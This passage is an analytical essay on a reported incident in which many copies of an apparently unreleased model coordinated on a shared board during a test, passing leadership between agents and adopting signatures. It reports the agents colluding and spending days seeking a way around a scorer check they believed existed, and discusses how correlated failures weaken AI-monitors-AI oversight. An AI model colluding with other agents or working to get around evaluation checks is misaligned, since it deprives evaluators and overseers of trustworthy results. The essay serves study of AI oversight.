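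The group had leaders, but they changed over time. After about ten hours, the agent that had started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Other agents directed most of the attack, and another became an important coordinator on 13 July, after the main leaders had stopped. Habits also spread without central direction. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, and a third copied the idea after seeing one.

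This fits Critch's definition of a robust agent-agnostic process fairly well. But a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July and activity then fell sharply, so nobody can tell whether the group would have survived losing only its leaders. The incident also gives little support to the claim that competition drives such processes, since the agents were mostly helping one another. It was nothing like gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI exceeding the limits of its task.

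The agents often coordinated badly. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another expressed alarm that someone had changed shared work it had asked others to leave alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Marginal Revolution's confidence that AIs won't collude seems less justified after this incident, at least for AIs inside one company. The incident provides little evidence about the post's own example, AIs in China and America, which different companies train for different purposes. METR's evidence is also limited because the researchers relied heavily on AI tools that they considered often unreliable to read the transcripts, and they couldn't run the main model themselves.

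### Are copies of one model one optimizer or many?

OpenAI used several models in the test, but METR identifies one unreleased model as the main one in the incident. So many of the agents were probably copies of the same model with different tasks.

Copies can work together easily. Agents often understood cryptic messages at once, and METR suggests that this may be because the sender was the same or a similar AI working on a similar task. But copies can also share mistakes. The agents on the board believed that the scorer would read a record of their work to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the right answers, which they had worked out how to produce within hours. Instead, they spent days looking for a way around the check.

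Shared mistakes matter for any plan to use AIs to watch other AIs. Suppose three AI reviewers check a company's decisions, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one harmful decision in a thousand. If they are copies that fail on the same cases, all three will miss one in ten, which is no better than a single reviewer. Checks and balances between AIs therefore depend on how much the AIs differ as well as how many there are.

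But copies don't always put the same goal first. Some agents risked their own results to gather information for the group. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and one told an agent that it had nothing to lose because its score was already spoiled. But the agent that had proposed one of these experiments withdrew when its turn came, because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed what the group would learn.

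Yudkowsky's definition makes both the whole board and each capable agent on it optimization processes. His prediction test helps decide which description to use. On the afternoon of 11 July, the group's aim was a good guide to what nearly every agent on the board would do, but the agent that withdrew from its own experiment was easier to predict from its individual score. The choice also depends on what someone wants to do about the agents. Retraining a model changes all its future copies, so a developer correcting a fault can treat them as one optimizer, but a security team has to treat them as many because stopping one leaves the others running.
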